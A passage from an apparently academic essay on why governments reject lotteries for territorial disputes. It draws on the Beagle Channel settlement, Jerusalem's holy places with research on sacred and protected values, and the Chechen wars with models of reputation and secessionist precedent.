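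A party can therefore consent to a draw and later refuse its result, even when one signature commits it to both. In 1971 Argentina's military government, under General Alejandro Lanusse, legally agreed to accept whatever the judges decided. By the time of the award, Argentina had returned to elected government and then had another coup, and Chile had also had a coup. The Argentine officers who rejected the award in 1978 had not signed the agreement themselves, but they belonged to the same armed forces that had.

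### What changed by 1984

The Pope's envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, spent two weeks flying between the two capitals. On 8 January 1979 both governments formally asked the Vatican to mediate and renounced the use of force. Samoré had added the clause renouncing force without telling them, and the foreign ministers first saw it when they arrived to sign.

In December 1980 the Pope proposed that Chile keep all the islands. Argentina would get navigation rights, limited facilities on the islands, and jurisdiction over a broad band of ocean beyond a narrow strip of Chilean sea, and the two countries would share the resources of both areas. Chile accepted within a month. Keesing's *Beagle Channel Dispute* (1981) reported that Argentina rejected the proposal in March 1981, but Laudy writes that it only sent a note of serious objections and never formally replied. The Vatican tolerated that ambiguity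 for three years. The loser of a lottery would find it harder to leave its answer unclear, because someone eventually has to take possession of the prize.

The junta invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and Britain had defeated it by June. The defeat discredited the military and led to elections. Raúl Alfonsín, who had promised to end the dispute with Chile, became president in December 1983. His government also wanted to cut military spending and reduce the army's influence, and it needed peace on the border to do so. An army facing such changes has the same reason to prefer an open dispute as the army in the first example.

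The final deal was close to the Pope's proposal. Argentina gave up the islands and the facilities on them. Chile accepted a narrow territorial sea and gave up its share in the waters beyond. The mediators had made it possible to divide what was at stake by separating the islands from the sea around them. The judges could not do this because they had to answer a narrow legal question.

Unlike in 1978, Argentina was getting something in return for the islands, and different people had to consent. The second change probably mattered more, because the Pope had offered Argentina a large area of sea in 1980 and the junta had still held out for islands. Argentine negotiators later told Laudy that no agreement was possible before Alfonsín took office.

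Alfonsín put the treaty to a non-binding referendum on 25 November 1984. Reuters reported that about 70,000 people came to hear him speak at a football stadium the day before, a few hours after a bomb blew a hole in its outer wall. According to *Argentine Beagle conflict dispute resolution referendum, 1984*, 82.6% of valid votes were in favour, on a turnout of 72.4%. *Taming the Beagle dispute*, written for the Christian Science Monitor soon after the vote, gives the result as 77% to 21%. The foreign ministers signed the treaty four days after the referendum.

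The treaty also needed the Argentine Senate, which approved it in March 1985 by 23 votes to 22. It would have failed if one senator in the majority had voted the other way, even though more than four in five voters had supported it. The treaty offered Argentina a good deal of sea in exchange for the islands. If Argentina had lost the islands in a lottery, its government would have had to ask the same senators to approve the loss with nothing in return.

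The treaty has held. In *40 years after the Beagle conflict*, Agenzia Fides describes the churches of both countries celebrating its anniversary.

### Courts as political cover

When domestic opponents stand in the way of a concession, a leader may want someone else to order it. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, call this political cover. They argue that leaders who expect to be punished heavily at home for a voluntary concession will prefer a court, because they can justify the concession more easily if judges have required it.

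They tested the idea on nearly 1,500 rounds of talks about disputed territory. Leaders were more likely to choose a court or arbitrators over further talks when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition and when the public cared a great deal about the dispute. Both results fit the theory, since these are the leaders who most need an excuse.

The finding concerns when leaders seek cover, not whether the cover works once they have lost. It also helps more in identifying which states go to court than when they go. *Dynamics of Settlement Failure and Litigation in Interstate Territorial Disputes*, a later doctoral dissertation, makes this second criticism of earlier research in general. Democracy and relative power often stay the same for decades, so they cannot explain why a dormant dispute suddenly goes to court.

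A binding award from five members of the world's highest court gave Videla as much political cover as a court can give, but it did not protect him from the junta. Hard-line officers thought any concession to Chile was weakness, whoever had ordered it. A ruling gives a leader cover only if his audience respects whoever made it. The Pope was respected in both countries, which were overwhelmingly Catholic, and Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, used that respect to justify accepting the Pope's 1980 proposal. Keesing's reported him as saying that the proposal was not entirely satisfactory but that Chile had accepted it because of the Pope's "moral force".

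A draw would give a losing leader less political cover than either. A leader who loses in court can say that the islands had belonged to the other country since 1881, so nobody gave them away, but one who loses a draw has to admit that the country may have had a good claim and lost anyway. A leader who goes to court can also point to years of effort, while no effort can improve a country's chances in a draw. The Beagle case took up three rounds of written pleadings and nearly seven weeks of hearings, and at both countries' request the judges inspected the islands, first from a Chilean naval ship and then from an Argentine one.

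But reasons also give the loser something to attack. Nearly all of Argentina's declaration is about the judges' reasoning. Argentina even complained that they had not reached a clear-cut conclusion and had merely found Chile's reading less weak than its own. The loser of a properly conducted draw would have no reasoning to attack, so to refuse the result it would have to admit openly that it was breaking its word.

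The reasons given for a ruling can also affect other disputes. Argentina objected that passages in the ruling favoured Chile's claims to islands further south and to the Strait of Magellan, which nobody had asked the judges to decide. Drawing lots for Picton, Nueva and Lennox would have implied nothing about any other place. A lottery therefore has an advantage for a government with several border disputes.

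I doubt these advantages would have changed the junta's mind. Its arguments were probably a justification for a refusal it wanted to make anyway.

### Consent in advance

States can weaken these barriers by settling as much as possible before the draw. In the second example, B would never agree to a draw that A's army could overturn, so the army must choose between an open dispute, worth 50 to it, and a draw it must obey, worth 60. It should vote for measures that would stop it from attacking later, and so should the coalition partner and parliament.

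Both parliaments could ratify both possible results beforehand, so that the loser's parliament had nothing to vote on. Each government could deposit a large sum with a third country and lose it if it disobeyed the result. A state that held the disputed island could hand it to neutral troops before the draw. Governments can also agree to a procedure before they know who will need it, as the 27 European governments did five months before the draw for the medicines agency.

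Argentina and Chile had twice agreed in advance on how to settle future disputes. In 1902 they accepted the British Crown as arbitrator, long before either knew what it stood to lose in the Beagle dispute. That treaty helped Chile bring Argentina to arbitration, though doing so took almost four years. In 1972 they signed another treaty, which sent disputes they could not settle by negotiation to the International Court of Justice. Argentina threatened war when Chile proposed to use this treaty, and in January 1982 announced that it would let it lapse. The Vatican spent most of that year persuading the two governments to extend the treaty for the Beagle dispute alone.

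Neutral troops would not have helped much either. Chile had controlled the islands for decades, so Argentina had nobody to withdraw and could have complied with the award by leaving the islands alone. Refusal would have been unattractive only if the junta itself had faced a heavy penalty or another government had replaced it.

A lottery could be quicker than arbitration. Nearly six years passed between the arbitration agreement and the award, and Argentina then had nine months in which to comply. Two governments could ratify a draw, hold it and begin the handover in a single day, which would leave very little time for a coup or a change of mind. But the loser would still have an army and could use it to resist the result later.

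## Jerusalem's holy places: stakes that may not be traded

Argentina and Chile made peace after mediators treated the disputed islands and the sea around them as separate issues. Negotiators have tried something similar in Jerusalem's Old City, over a walled platform of about 14 hectares that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif, or Noble Sanctuary. They have tried to separate sovereignty over the platform from control of prayer, policing and digging there. For many people on both sides, the platform is a sacred value, meaning that they would not give it up for any payment.

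### One hill, two sanctuaries

Both ancient Jewish temples stood on the Temple Mount, and the Romans destroyed the second around 70 CE. The Western Wall, which supports the Mount's platform, is now the main place of Jewish prayer. Muslims believe that Muhammad came to the same site on his night journey and rose to heaven. The al-Aqsa Mosque and the Dome of the Rock help make Jerusalem the third-holiest city in Islam. *Jerusalem's status won't be as easy to settle* (Sasley, 2016) notes that religious Muslims often regard the holy sites as a waqf, a trust that belongs to God. A government that shares this belief would not consider the sites its property to sell.

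Jordan held the Old City from 1948 until Israel captured it in 1967. Israel took charge of security but left an Islamic trust, backed by Jordan, to run the platform. Under this arrangement non-Muslims could visit but not pray, although Jewish prayer there has become more common in recent years. At first, the chief rabbis made the arrangement easier by telling Jews not to go onto the platform, in case they walked over the Temple's innermost area while ritually impure.

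The best-known proposals for the site avoid giving everything to one side:

- The United Nations partition plan of 1947 would have put the whole city under international rule.
- At Camp David in 2000, American negotiators suggested that the Palestinians have custody of the platform while Israel kept sovereignty. That December, President Clinton proposed Palestinian sovereignty over the platform and Israeli sovereignty over the Western Wall, with limits on digging underneath.
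- In 2008 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, offered to suspend the question. Israel, a Palestinian state, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United States would have looked after the holy places together, and nobody would have been sovereign.
- Others would assign sovereignty to God. *The Sovereignity Belongs to God Option for the Temple Mount/Haram al-Sharif* starts from public opinion, which makes it politically impossible for either leadership to accept the other side's exclusive sovereignty.

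None of these plans includes a draw. A draw would make one side the exclusive sovereign, so each leader would have to accept a large chance of a result that their own public will not tolerate. Both sides would also be staking a good deal that they already hold, as India and Pakistan would have been after their ceasefire. Israel controls security and the Western Wall, and Muslims have the mosques.

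### Why the site is hard to halve

The political scientist Ron Hassner, in *To Halve and to Hold* (2003), attributes the difficulty to the nature of sacred space. Believers see a holy place as a single whole that loses its value if divided. Its boundaries are fixed, so negotiators cannot shift them to make a deal easier. Nothing can replace it, because the event that made it holy happened there. Dumper, in *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, uses Hassner's term "non-fungible" for this last quality. He also recalls that a very senior Jerusalem cleric urged him to keep clerics out of the negotiations.

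The dispute at Ayodhya in India fits this account. A Hindu crowd tore down the Babri Mosque in 1992, and in 2010 a court divided the site into three parts, two for Hindu parties and one for a Muslim party. All three parties appealed. In 2019 the Supreme Court gave the Hindus the whole site and the Muslims five acres elsewhere. But holy places can be shared. In Hebron, after a Jewish settler killed 29 Muslims at prayer in 1994, the Israeli authorities partitioned the Cave of the Patriarchs between Jewish and Muslim worshippers, and each community has the whole building to itself on ten days a year. This suggests that believers can live with a division, but it is weaker evidence that they would agree to one, because neither community chose the arrangement.

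Stacie Goddard argues that politics makes territory indivisible. In a summary of her book in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), she calls indivisible territory a social construct and a contingent outcome. Politicians justify their claims in whatever way will win them support, and those justifications then limit what they can concede. A leader who says that a hill is needed for defence can give it up in return for a demilitarised zone. If the same leader says that God promised the hill to the nation, religious voters may join the coalition, but they will leave if the leader later accepts half. The other side hears a claim that leaves no room for its own and responds with an equally absolute one.

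Jerusalem's history gives this account some support. Goddard (2009), in *Dividing the Holy City*, describes how a British commission of the 1930s recommended partitioning Palestine on the ground that "half a loaf is better than no bread". The commission wanted Britain to keep Jerusalem. In 1947 the Zionist leadership accepted the United Nations plan, under which the Jewish state would have had no part of the city. By 1980 Israel's parliament was declaring Jerusalem "complete and united". The religious importance of the Temple Mount had not changed in 33 years, but the politics had. (So had possession, which matters too. It is easier to accept a plan that withholds a holy place than one that takes it away.)

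If politicians made the site indivisible, they might be able to make it divisible again. Monica Toft, who has studied conflicts over homelands, doubts this. People made Jerusalem indivisible, whereas the baby in the judgement of Solomon was indivisible by nature. But Toft sees no reason to expect a man-made obstacle to be easier to overcome, unless someone can show that constructed beliefs are easy to change.

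In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, the anthropologist Richard Sosis argues that Hassner conflates sacred space with sacred land, which believers treat differently. A sacred space, such as a temple or a cemetery, has walls, entrances and rules of behaviour. Sacred land is much vaguer. Religious Jews in the Israeli town of Tzfat told Sosis that the air of Israel was holy, but looked blank when he asked whether air became holy when it crossed the border from Jordan. Others told him that holy graves protected Tzfat and nearby Meron from attack. After a suicide bomber killed nine people at the Meron junction in 2002, they said that the junction lay outside Meron's historical boundaries.

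Sosis concludes that believers have in mind an ideal land that must stay whole, but live in a physical land that negotiators can divide. From 1972 Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet in 2005 Israel removed its settlers from it. His evidence comes mostly from one religion and one country, and he relies partly on what people said in conversation. Even if he is right, his optimism does not extend to the Temple Mount, because he names it as a sacred space and thinks such spaces are generally indivisible. He and Hassner agree about the Temple Mount, though they disagree about the city.

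### When consent is the wrong

Robert Powell's answer to all three would be that a draw at the same odds beats a war, whatever makes the site indivisible.

His proof assumes that each side cares only about who ends up with the prize and how much of it survives. Some believers also care about what they have done to get or keep it. For them, losing a holy place in a war is a disaster, but agreeing to a procedure that might give it away could be a sin, even if they kept the place. A war and a draw with the same odds are therefore not equivalent to them, because only the draw requires their consent.

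Psychologists have studied such attitudes as "protected values", which *Protected Values* (1997) describes as absolute rules about actions rather than their consequences. According to evidence reviewed by Baron and Leshner (2000) in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would make no difference to any tree. They are also less willing than others to destroy one forest to prevent the destruction of more. In three experiments reported in *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron found that people with protected values were especially inclined to judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions.

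Suppose B holds a shrine and would have a 40% chance of keeping it in a war, and A offers a lottery that gives B a 50% chance. The shrine would be safer, and nobody would die. A believer who follows a rule against staking the shrine would still refuse, even if the lottery gave B a 90% chance, much as the forest-lover will not cut down one forest to save two.

Powell could reply that this is another drawback of a draw, like the resentment of a loser who gets no reasons, and that it rules out a draw only if it is greater than what war would destroy. That reply works if a large enough benefit could outweigh the wrong. If no benefit could, Powell is still right that a draw would waste less than war, but the two sides are no longer choosing on that basis.

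The argument is stronger for a defender than for an attacker. Israelis or Palestinians who resisted an attack on the site could say they had not chosen to risk anything. Whoever started a war for the site would have put it at stake as deliberately as someone who drew lots, and perhaps endangered the buildings too.

### Money for Jerusalem

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people with sacred values respond to a deal. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All opposed compromise on the issues in question. Some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, also rejected any trade, however great the benefit to their people. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers when the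 issue was the land of Israel, 54% of the students when it was Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and more than 80% of the refugees when it was the right of return.

In each experiment a third of the respondents, chosen at random, read about a peace deal that required their side to give up something important. Another third read about the same deal with a material benefit added. The rest read about it with a symbolic concession from the enemy instead. These were four of the six sets of offers:

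| Who was asked | The basic deal | Material addition | Symbolic addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Two states, and Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Two states, and Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
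| Settlers | Two states, and Israel recognises the legitimacy of the right of return but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the land |
| Refugees | Two states, and Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

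The symbolic additions gave the respondents almost nothing they could use. The settlers' first deal, for instance, already said Israel would take in no refugees, so the Palestinians were renouncing a right they could no longer exercise.

Settlers and students who were not absolutists were less hostile to a deal when it came with an added benefit. The added benefit made absolutists in all three groups angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust by about half, and the odds that an absolutist settler would express intense support for a violent response by three quarters. The effect on the settlers' average support for violence was less certain. Absolutists were less outraged by the deals with symbolic concessions, but this does not mean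 that they came to like them.

The third row of the table matters most for a lottery because the benefit offered was a life free of war, which is also the main attraction of a draw. Offering it still made the absolutists more hostile. A mediator who recommended a draw for the Temple Mount by listing the lives and money it would save might therefore provoke the same reaction.

That is an inference, because the experiments offered only trades, never a lottery. On the other hand, a draw looks a little like the mutual sacrifice that calmed the absolutists, since both parties put a sacred thing at risk and each concedes by taking part that the other has some claim. But the absolutists could equally see it as two desecrations instead of one. Only an experiment that included a draw among the offers could settle the question.

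### Replications and doubts

The same researchers and their colleagues have also found the effect among Indonesian students at Islamic schools, Indian Muslims asked about Kashmir, Hindus asked about the Babri Mosque and Iranians asked about their nuclear programme, in studies listed in *Psychology out of the Laboratory* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2011). The mosque study most resembles the Temple Mount dispute, since it also concerned a holy site that two religions claimed.

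The Iranian evidence is mixed. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, surveyed 1,997 Iranians online. About 14% of those asked about nuclear energy treated it as sacred. A payment of $40 billion or a threat of sanctions made them less supportive of giving it up and led them to predict more public anger. Neither had this effect on the 13% who held nuclear weapons sacred. Holding a value sacred may therefore not be enough to make incentives backfire. But the second group had only 75 people, and the difference between energy and weapons was not statistically significant when tested directly.

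All these studies share authors, which is a weakness. A separate team, Manekin, Grossman and Mitts (2018), studied a related question in *Contested Ground*. Their survey experiments showed that many Israeli Jews, including voters for centrist parties, are attached to the West Bank for non-material reasons. They conclude that this considerably narrows what an Israeli leader can offer, whichever parties are in the coalition.

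Baron and Leshner question whether protected values are as absolute as people claim. They read 50 students a list of 13 acts, such as felling an old-growth forest, and on average the students called 57% of the acts unacceptable whatever the benefits. When asked to think of exceptions, the students thought of some in about half of these cases, but changed only about a tenth of their answers. In later experiments, people were less likely to insist on a protected value when the violation was smaller or less probable. Baron and Leshner suggest that people who call a value absolute are thinking of a violation of a certain size and likelihood.

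This is the closest any of these studies comes to a lottery. A draw need not be taboo if people will tolerate a small enough risk to something sacred, but two rivals for one prize cannot both face a small risk. If each side will accept at most a 10% chance of losing the site, no draw can satisfy both, because their chances of losing must add up to at least 100%.

Spreading the risk over time would make a lottery easier for the holder to accept. A 1% chance of losing the site each year might seem negligible to people who would never accept a 40% chance, even though the risk over 50 years is about 40%. But the holder's opponents at home could make the same calculation, and the other side would have to accept only a 1% chance of gaining the site each year.

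Ginges and colleagues also describe experiments in which respondents' moral views determined whether they chose to gamble. In one, respondents chose between saving 200 of 600 hostages for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. People usually prefer the certain option when outcomes are described as lives saved. The researchers labelled one option military and the other diplomatic. When the story included past torture of hostages, which made force seem right, most people chose a military gamble over a certain diplomatic rescue. Without the torture, most chose a diplomatic gamble over a certain military rescue.

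In another experiment, American students and people in Lagos were asked whether they approved of a plan to rescue 100 hostages. Those who read about a negotiation wanted it to save most of the hostages, while those who read about an attack would, on average, still support it if it saved only one. A draw is peaceful and its odds are known, so people may judge it by its likely result, as they judged the negotiation, while they judge a war for the holy places by whether it is right to fight.

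The respondents were thus willing to gamble on the option they thought right. If they objected to a draw for a holy place, it would probably be because of what the draw meant rather than because it involved chance.

### Lots before God

The Hebrew Bible often describes decisions made by lot. In Numbers, God tells Moses to divide Canaan among the tribes by lot, with more land for the larger tribes. In Joshua, men from seven tribes survey the remaining land and write a description of it in seven parts, which Joshua assigns by casting lots before God at Shiloh. While the Temple stood, the high priest drew lots on the Temple Mount each Day of Atonement to decide which of two goats to sacrifice and which to send into the wilderness.

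The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, describes another draw there. Priests who wanted to clear the ashes from the altar used to race up its ramp, and the first to get near the top won. One day, when two priests were level, one pushed the other, who fell and broke his leg. The court then replaced the race with a lottery. It did on a small scale what Powell proposes, replacing a harmful contest with a draw, and did so on the site now in dispute. But the priests served the same God under the same court, and the loser could try again the next day.

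Islamic tradition also distinguishes between uses of chance. The Quran forbids gambling and divination with arrows, but describes men casting lots with their pens to decide who would care for Mary. According to a well-known tradition, Muhammad drew lots among his wives to choose who would travel with him.

In his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas distinguished lots that divide things from lots that seek advice or foretell the future. He thought that people who cannot agree on how to share something and leave it to fortune are guilty at most of a little vanity. They may also ask God to decide, but only out of necessity and with reverence. He held that asking without need tempts God, and that nobody should choose bishops by lot.

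Some English Puritans later held that every lot appeals to God, so people who played dice were misusing something holy. Thomas Gataker replied that an ordinary lot is a chance event and carries no special message. He argued, among other things, that people sometimes let an unknown past event decide, such as whether a coin already on the table shows heads, and even God cannot alter the past. Elster points out that somebody still has to settle which result favours whom, and God could guide that choice.

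Gataker's view made lots respectable for everyday use, but it also removed the best reason for accepting one over a holy place. If God decides a lot, believers who take part are asking the owner of the place to choose who will hold it. They consent out of obedience, and the loser has a reason to accept the result that people today don't find in a coin toss. The odds hardly matter either, since God can pick one slip out of a hundred as easily as one out of two. Powell's draw, which bases each side's chances on the strength of its army, would seem absurd to someone who believed this.

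If nobody determines how the lot falls, each side has left the site to chance. The draw then resembles a trade in which each side accepts a chance of losing the holy place in return for less conflict.

Drawing lots before God would in some ways suit the plan to give God the sovereignty, but it would face an obstacle that the tribes did not. Joshua's lots divided land among allies who had already agreed that each would have a share. The Israelites fought the Canaanites rather than draw lots with them. Many believing Jews and Muslims also think that God has already spoken about this place, through the promise to Abraham or the journey of Muhammad. To them, asking again would show a lack of faith, and Aquinas might have called it tempting God. Religious authorities on both sides would have to rule that a lot was permissible, and those on the losing side could later adopt Gataker's view that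 lots do not reveal God's will.

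## Chechnya: the fear of inviting the next challenger

In December 1994 the Russian army invaded Chechnya, a republic of about a million people in the North Caucasus that had declared independence three years earlier. Russia had some twenty other republics, most of them named after an ethnic minority. President Boris Yeltsin warned parliament that month of a "possible domino effect" if Chechnya gained the right to secede. A government with this fear may refuse a lottery over one region, even if it would prefer the lottery to a war there, because agreeing could encourage other regions to challenge it.

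### Two wars and a postponement

In 1989 about seven in ten people in Chechnya were Chechens. Toft recounts in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (2001) that the Soviet government deported most Chechens in 1944, and that more than a quarter of the deportees died. Dzhokhar Dudayev was born a few weeks before the deportation and became a Soviet air force general. As Chechen leader, he declared independence in November 1991. In 1994 the Russian government armed his Chechen opponents. That September about 200,000 people came to hear Dudayev speak, and by December Yeltsin had turned to the army.

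The war went badly for Russia. In August 1996 the two sides signed an accord at Khasavyurt, in neighbouring Dagestan, that put off a decision on Chechnya's status until the end of 2001. In practice, Chechnya was independent until Russian troops returned in 1999. The postponement let the Russian government withdraw its troops without conceding that a republic had a right to leave. Agreeing to a lottery would have required that concession before anyone knew the result.

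In August 1999, rebels opposed to the Chechen president, Aslan Maskhadov, invaded Dagestan, where Russian troops and local villagers fought them, according to a 2002 Brookings history of the Chechen wars. Bombs then destroyed apartment blocks in several Russian cities, and the government blamed Chechens. Maskhadov had asked for negotiations several times, as George notes in *The Politics of Ethnic Separatism in Russia and Georgia* (2009), but the Russian government rebuffed him and sent the army back. Tens of thousands of people died in the two wars.

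### What Russia's leaders feared

Yeltsin wrote in his memoirs that his security council unanimously agreed to use force, because letting Chechnya go "would be the beginning of the collapse of the country". Vladimir Putin told troops there in January 2000 that their task was "putting an end to the disintegration of Russia", according to PONARS Eurasia. He later said there had been a real possibility in 1999 that the whole Caucasus would break away (Abbas, in *Putin and Berezovsky Comment on 1999 Provocation*).

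Leaders defending a war have a reason to exaggerate what would have happened without it. Yeltsin may also have feared what his opponents would do to him if he lost territory. But the Soviet Union had broken up only three years before the first invasion, as one republic after another left, and Yeltsin had led Russia's own bid for independence.

Toft argues that an ethnic dispute is likely to become a war when a minority demands independence and the state treats the land as indivisible. The minority sees the land as a homeland it will not trade, and the state worries about setting a precedent. Suppose a country has a poor region that drains its budget and a rich one with oil and gold. Letting the poor region go would save money, but the rich one might then ask to leave too. This would explain why states often fight long wars over land of little value. Griffiths (2017) also describes this pattern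 in *Who Counts?*.

Tatarstan, an oil-producing republic on the Volga, signed a treaty with Moscow in February 1994. Tatars were slightly less than half of its population, and most Tatars lived elsewhere in Russia, so Toft thinks they had neither the strength nor the legitimacy to demand independence. Their leaders bargained over taxes and oil revenue, which both sides could divide.

Toft also tested the theory on 237 minorities and found weaker support for the role of precedent. Violence was somewhat less common in regions with valuable resources, which suggests that states were not fighting mainly for wealth. But minorities in countries with three or more concentrated ethnic groups were not significantly more likely to be in violent conflicts. Nearly all the minorities in the data lived in such countries, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

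### Bluffing against a line of challengers

The standard model of this fear comes from economics. A chain store may start a ruinous price war against its first local rival to scare off rivals in other towns. In the political version, a government takes the place of the store and regions take the place of the rivals. The regions do not know whether the government is tough and would rather fight than let any of them go, or weak and would rather concede if it had only one region to consider.

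If a weak government concedes to the first region, the others learn that it is weak and make claims of their own. If it fights, they remain unsure, because a tough government would have fought too. A weak government therefore has a reason to bluff by fighting while many regions remain to be deterred, and less reason as fewer remain. The bluff depends on the regions' doubt, because if everyone knew that the government was weak, the last region would expect a concession whatever had happened before. Fighting the second-last region would then deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier region, back to the first.

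In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (2011), Tingley and Walter had people play this game in a laboratory at Princeton. Each defender faced four or eight challengers in turn, and each challenger could see how the defender had responded to earlier ones. Challengers knew only that a defender had a one-in-three chance of being tough. A weak defender earned 300 points if a challenger stayed out, 160 for backing down and 70 for fighting. Fighting therefore earned a weak defender 90 points less than backing down, but deterring one later challenger gained 140.

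Backing down did invite more challenges, and weak defenders who fought the first challenger earned more in later rounds. When there was only one challenger, weak defenders fought just 8% of the time, so few fought for its own sake. One player, who said the strategy took a while to figure out, advised weak defenders to fight at the start so that later challengers would think they were strong.

However, nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Defenders who faced eight challengers were no more likely to fight than those who faced four, and they were less likely to fight the first one. This counts against the idea that governments with more potential challengers fight harder.

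### Ten regions and a free draw

Suppose a country has ten regions, each worth 10 to the central government, and one demands independence. The government can crush it at a loss of 15, or offer it a lottery with a 20% chance of independence.

| What the government does | What the other nine regions do | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crushes the first claim | Stay quiet | 15 |
| Offers a draw | Stay quiet | 2 |
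| Offers a draw | All claim one too | 20 |

If the first claim were the only one, the government would clearly do better to settle it by a draw than to fight. But if every region can get the same draw by asking, all ten will ask, and the government will lose less by fighting the first. It should prefer war only if a draw would lead to at least eight claims in total, including the first.

The war also has to deter the other regions. If they make claims anyway and get their draws, the government loses 18 on top of the 15. Even if it is certain that all nine would otherwise make claims, it should fight only if it is at least 72% sure that the war will deter them. The example assumes that the government wins, but Russia suffered the losses of its first war and then had to withdraw.

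A standing offer of lotteries would attract claims even if nobody doubted the government's resolve, because a region certain to lose a war would still gain from a 20% chance, without risk, of something it wants. Tatarstan's leader, Mintimer Shaimiev, said in 1992 that he had never talked of independence. If Russia had offered every republic a lottery it could enter without risk, his nationalist rivals would have asked why he was not entering.

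Setting the odds by military strength, as Powell's draw does, would remove much of this reward. Suppose the first region would have a 20% chance of winning a war and each of the other nine a 1% chance. If all ten claim draws at those odds, the expected loss is only 2.9. But every region would have a reason to buy weapons, since a stronger militia would improve its odds in the draw without any fighting.

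### Do governments with more potential separatists concede less?

Using data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002, Walter (2006) found in *Building Reputation* that governments were less likely to accommodate one movement when the country had more ethnic groups and more valuable land that other groups might later claim. In *Reputation and Civil War*, Walter argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to warn its other minorities that they would suffer heavy losses if they tried to secede.

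In *SDM*, Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) compiled a new dataset and could not reproduce Walter's result. They identified 464 self-determination movements between 1945 and 2012, whereas Walter's main analysis covered 86 and included too many violent ones. A newer version of the dataset, *SDM 2.0*, has 502 movements up to 2020. The two studies also differed on what governments had done. Among the 51 movements in both datasets, Walter recorded no concession in 59% of cases, while Sambanis and colleagues recorded none in only 4%, or 16% under a stricter definition of a concession.

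With the new figures, the link between the number of ethnic groups and refusal disappeared. In a separate sample of 101 movements, governments with more ethnic groups conceded slightly more, if anything. Leaving India out of the original data also made the result statistically insignificant.

In Chechnya, one of the disputed cases, Walter recorded no concession. Sambanis and colleagues point out that Russia's Federal Treaty of 1992 offered the republics extensive autonomy, and that Yeltsin offered Chechnya a power-sharing arrangement in 1997 if it rejoined Russia. Counting these as concessions seems a little generous, since the Chechens wanted independence and refused both. But the offers show that the Russian government was willing to bargain over everything except independence, which a lottery would have put at stake.

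Sambanis and colleagues accept part of the reputation argument. They think a precedent matters only when later claimants resemble the first, and that counting ethnic groups is a poor way to find out how many are similar.

### Do concessions bring more rebellions?

Governments may refuse to make concessions for fear of rebellions that would never have happened. In *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, Forsberg (2013) found that ethnic groups in the post-Cold War period were no more likely to take up arms after nearby groups had won territorial concessions.

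Bormann and Savun's *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War* offers an explanation for the conflicting results. It follows 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries from 1946 to 2013 and separates concessions made after fighting from those made without it. Autonomy granted after a war made new rebellions more likely, but mainly among groups that had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. Their risk of rebellion rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year, and the increase faded over about ten years. Autonomy granted without a war had no clear effect, although the estimate is imprecise.

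Bormann and Savun illustrate this with India. In the 1950s Nehru's government made concessions to peaceful language movements, and other peaceful movements followed. In the late 1960s Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists, and violent movements spread in the north-east. A rebel leader from the Bodo people later complained that the government "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force".

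If this is right, a government that plans to offer a draw should do so before any fighting. The risk of further rebellion was especially high when a government defeated rebels and then gave them autonomy anyway. But an early draw could still encourage many other groups to make peaceful claims, as Nehru's concessions did, and each would want its own draw.

No other republic left Russia after the Khasavyurt accord, although giving Chechnya practical independence after a war should have set a dangerous precedent. Most other republics already had some autonomy, and the Wilson Center discussion *The Current Crisis in Dagestan and Chechnya* held that no other region had a mass movement for independence. The largest nationalist rally in Tatarstan had drawn 15,000 people from a population of 3.6 million. Russia was therefore probably much closer to the example with a single claimant than to the one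 with ten, though its leaders could not be sure of that in 1994.

They could reply that the other republics stayed quiet because of the war. According to Brookings, a Tatar spokesman said in 1998 that Chechnya should be a warning to everybody. But Tatarstan had signed its treaty ten months before the first invasion, so the war cannot explain that settlement. Writing about the second war in the Wilson Center's *Evolution of Center-Periphery Relations*, the analyst Emil Payin argues nearly the opposite, that Yeltsin's concessions had calmed the republics and that Putin's pressure on their leaders was reviving separatism.

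### Reputation between states

Many scholars doubt that backing down does much harm to a state's dealings with other states. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that observers usually attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances rather than weak character, and so do not expect it to back down again. Daryl Press studied crises from the 1930s to the Cuban missile crisis in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) and concluded that leaders judged a threat by the other side's current power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before.

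Tingley and Walter read their experiment as evidence against such doubts, because its challengers responded to past behaviour. But those challengers had almost no other information. A real government can also count its rival's tanks and consider how much the rival cares about the land.

Reputation should matter more within a country than between states, because one government faces several similar claimants who can all see how it treats the others. If two states dispute a single island and neither has a similar dispute elsewhere, a draw would encourage few other challengers, though a state with many contested borders would have more reason to worry. Reputation therefore explains Russia's refusal to gamble on Chechnya better than it explains the general absence of lotteries between states.

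### Would a draw look weaker than a concession?

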